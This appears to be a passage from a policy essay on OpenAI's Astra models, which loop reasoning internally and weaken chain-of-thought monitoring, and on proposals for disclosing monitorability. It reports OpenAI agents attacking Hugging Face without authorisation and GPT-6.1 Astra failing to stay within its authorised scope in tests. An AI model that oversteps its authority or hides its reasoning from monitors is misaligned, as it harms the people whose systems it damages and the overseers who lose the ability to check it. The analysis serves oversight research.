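Whatever the motive, recurrent depth avoided most of the problems that discourage incumbents from exploring. OpenAI could sell Astra to its existing customers as a replacement for its older models, so it didn't need to find a new market. It could keep its chips and most of its methods. It could also choose how much looping to use, whereas a switch to world models would have been closer to all or nothing. Astra still writes out much of its reasoning, so OpenAI has not left the current paradigm. But a company could leave it gradually by adding a few more loops to each model, without ever funding a project that seemed unlikely to succeed.

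OpenAI had its own reasons to keep its models' reasoning legible. In July 2026, its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without authorisation. OpenAI later said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught them had it been running. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the agents' reasoning was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened. By releasing a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, OpenAI weakened a tool that it used, and so bore some of the harm itself. The harm from setting a precedent would fall mostly on the public and other companies.

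Some OpenAI staff apparently thought the company had gone too far. Around the start of October, it dismissed three safety employees, including Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, the 2025 paper's first two authors. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* (2026) reports that the three had raised concerns that OpenAI might be giving its models a new ability to conceal their thinking. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute its account. The episode is evidence of disagreement inside the company, but it reveals little about why the leadership chose the design.

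### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

Later the same month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story that Reuters (2026) relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI showed restraint at the release stage, after it had already paid for the research and built the model. The decision lost it sales, but it could still learn just as much from the project. The delay for customers was also short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

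The two decisions suggest that some hazards restrain an incumbent more than others. A model that exceeds its authority can damage a customer's systems, and the customer will know whom to blame. Lower monitorability is easier to accept when the model otherwise tests well, because it does no damage by itself and makes other problems harder to notice, even for the company that would have to answer for them. Two cases are not enough to establish this, and OpenAI may simply have judged GPT-6.1 Astra to be the more dangerous model.

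### Limits and promises

OpenAI has promised not to let monitoring get worse "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. The system card does not specify the limit, so outsiders could not tell whether a future model had crossed it, although OpenAI said it would share more about its approach. OpenAI also says that monitoring need not depend on the chain of thought and might use a model's internal numbers instead, so it could keep its promise even if written reasoning disappeared.

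OpenAI's main rivals have made conditional offers of access. Google DeepMind has said it may show evaluators a model's original chain of thought where this is proportionate to a specific purpose. Anthropic has said it would "generally seek" to share architectural details with outside evaluators if those details were highly relevant to assessing risk, but it warned that they could easily leak. Such access would help evaluators find out whether a company was using deep loops, but would not prevent the company from using them.

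### What companies could disclose

Outsiders learned about Astra's reported design from a leak two days before the release. A week after the release, Shlegeris's organisation, Redwood Research, published *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026). It would have companies report such designs regularly by publishing the opaque serial depth of all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes that only employees use. An outside organisation would verify the figures, possibly by interviewing staff so that it would not have to see the designs.

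Companies would also share evidence of how monitorable these models were, perhaps every six months, and let outside experts run their own tests. Finally, each company would publish a policy on how it weighs performance against monitorability and disclose how much it invests in designs that allow much more latent reasoning. Redwood Research suggests reporting the rough share of research computing and the number of researchers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts lack this information. For this one kind of research, it would show, long before there was a product to release, whether an incumbent was seriously pursuing a hazardous approach. Redwood Research adds that a company can abandon a design more easily at that stage.

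Davies and Bearman propose five disclosures, which concentrate more on the finished model:

| Disclosure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Outside access to the chain of thought and relevant details of the architecture | Whether the model still needs written reasoning for hard problems |
| A legibility score from 0 to 4 | Whether a person can follow the text |
| Results from several tests of faithfulness | Whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer |
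| The share of harmful behaviour that monitors miss | Whether monitoring works |
| Monitors' results with and without the chain of thought | How much the written reasoning adds |

An audit of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind found that no company had reported all five, but that each of the five had been reported by at least one company. The companies use different tests, so their results are hard to compare. A common method would let outsiders reliably judge whether Astra is less monitorable than Claude or Gemini, which they can't do now.

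Disclosure puts a company at a disadvantage if its rivals don't do the same. OpenAI measured the loss of monitorability and published it, and much of the criticism it received quoted its own system card. A company that ran no such tests would have had no bad results for critics to quote. Rivals could also learn from detailed figures on depth that a hazardous design was worth copying, and Redwood Research accepts that its plan would involve sharing some intellectual property. Both problems would be smaller if every leading company reported the same things. Careful companies would no longer look worse than careless ones, and each company could see whether its rivals were protecting monitorability too.

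However, Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough to change a company's decision. They note that OpenAI released Astra while acknowledging that its reasoning was harder to monitor.
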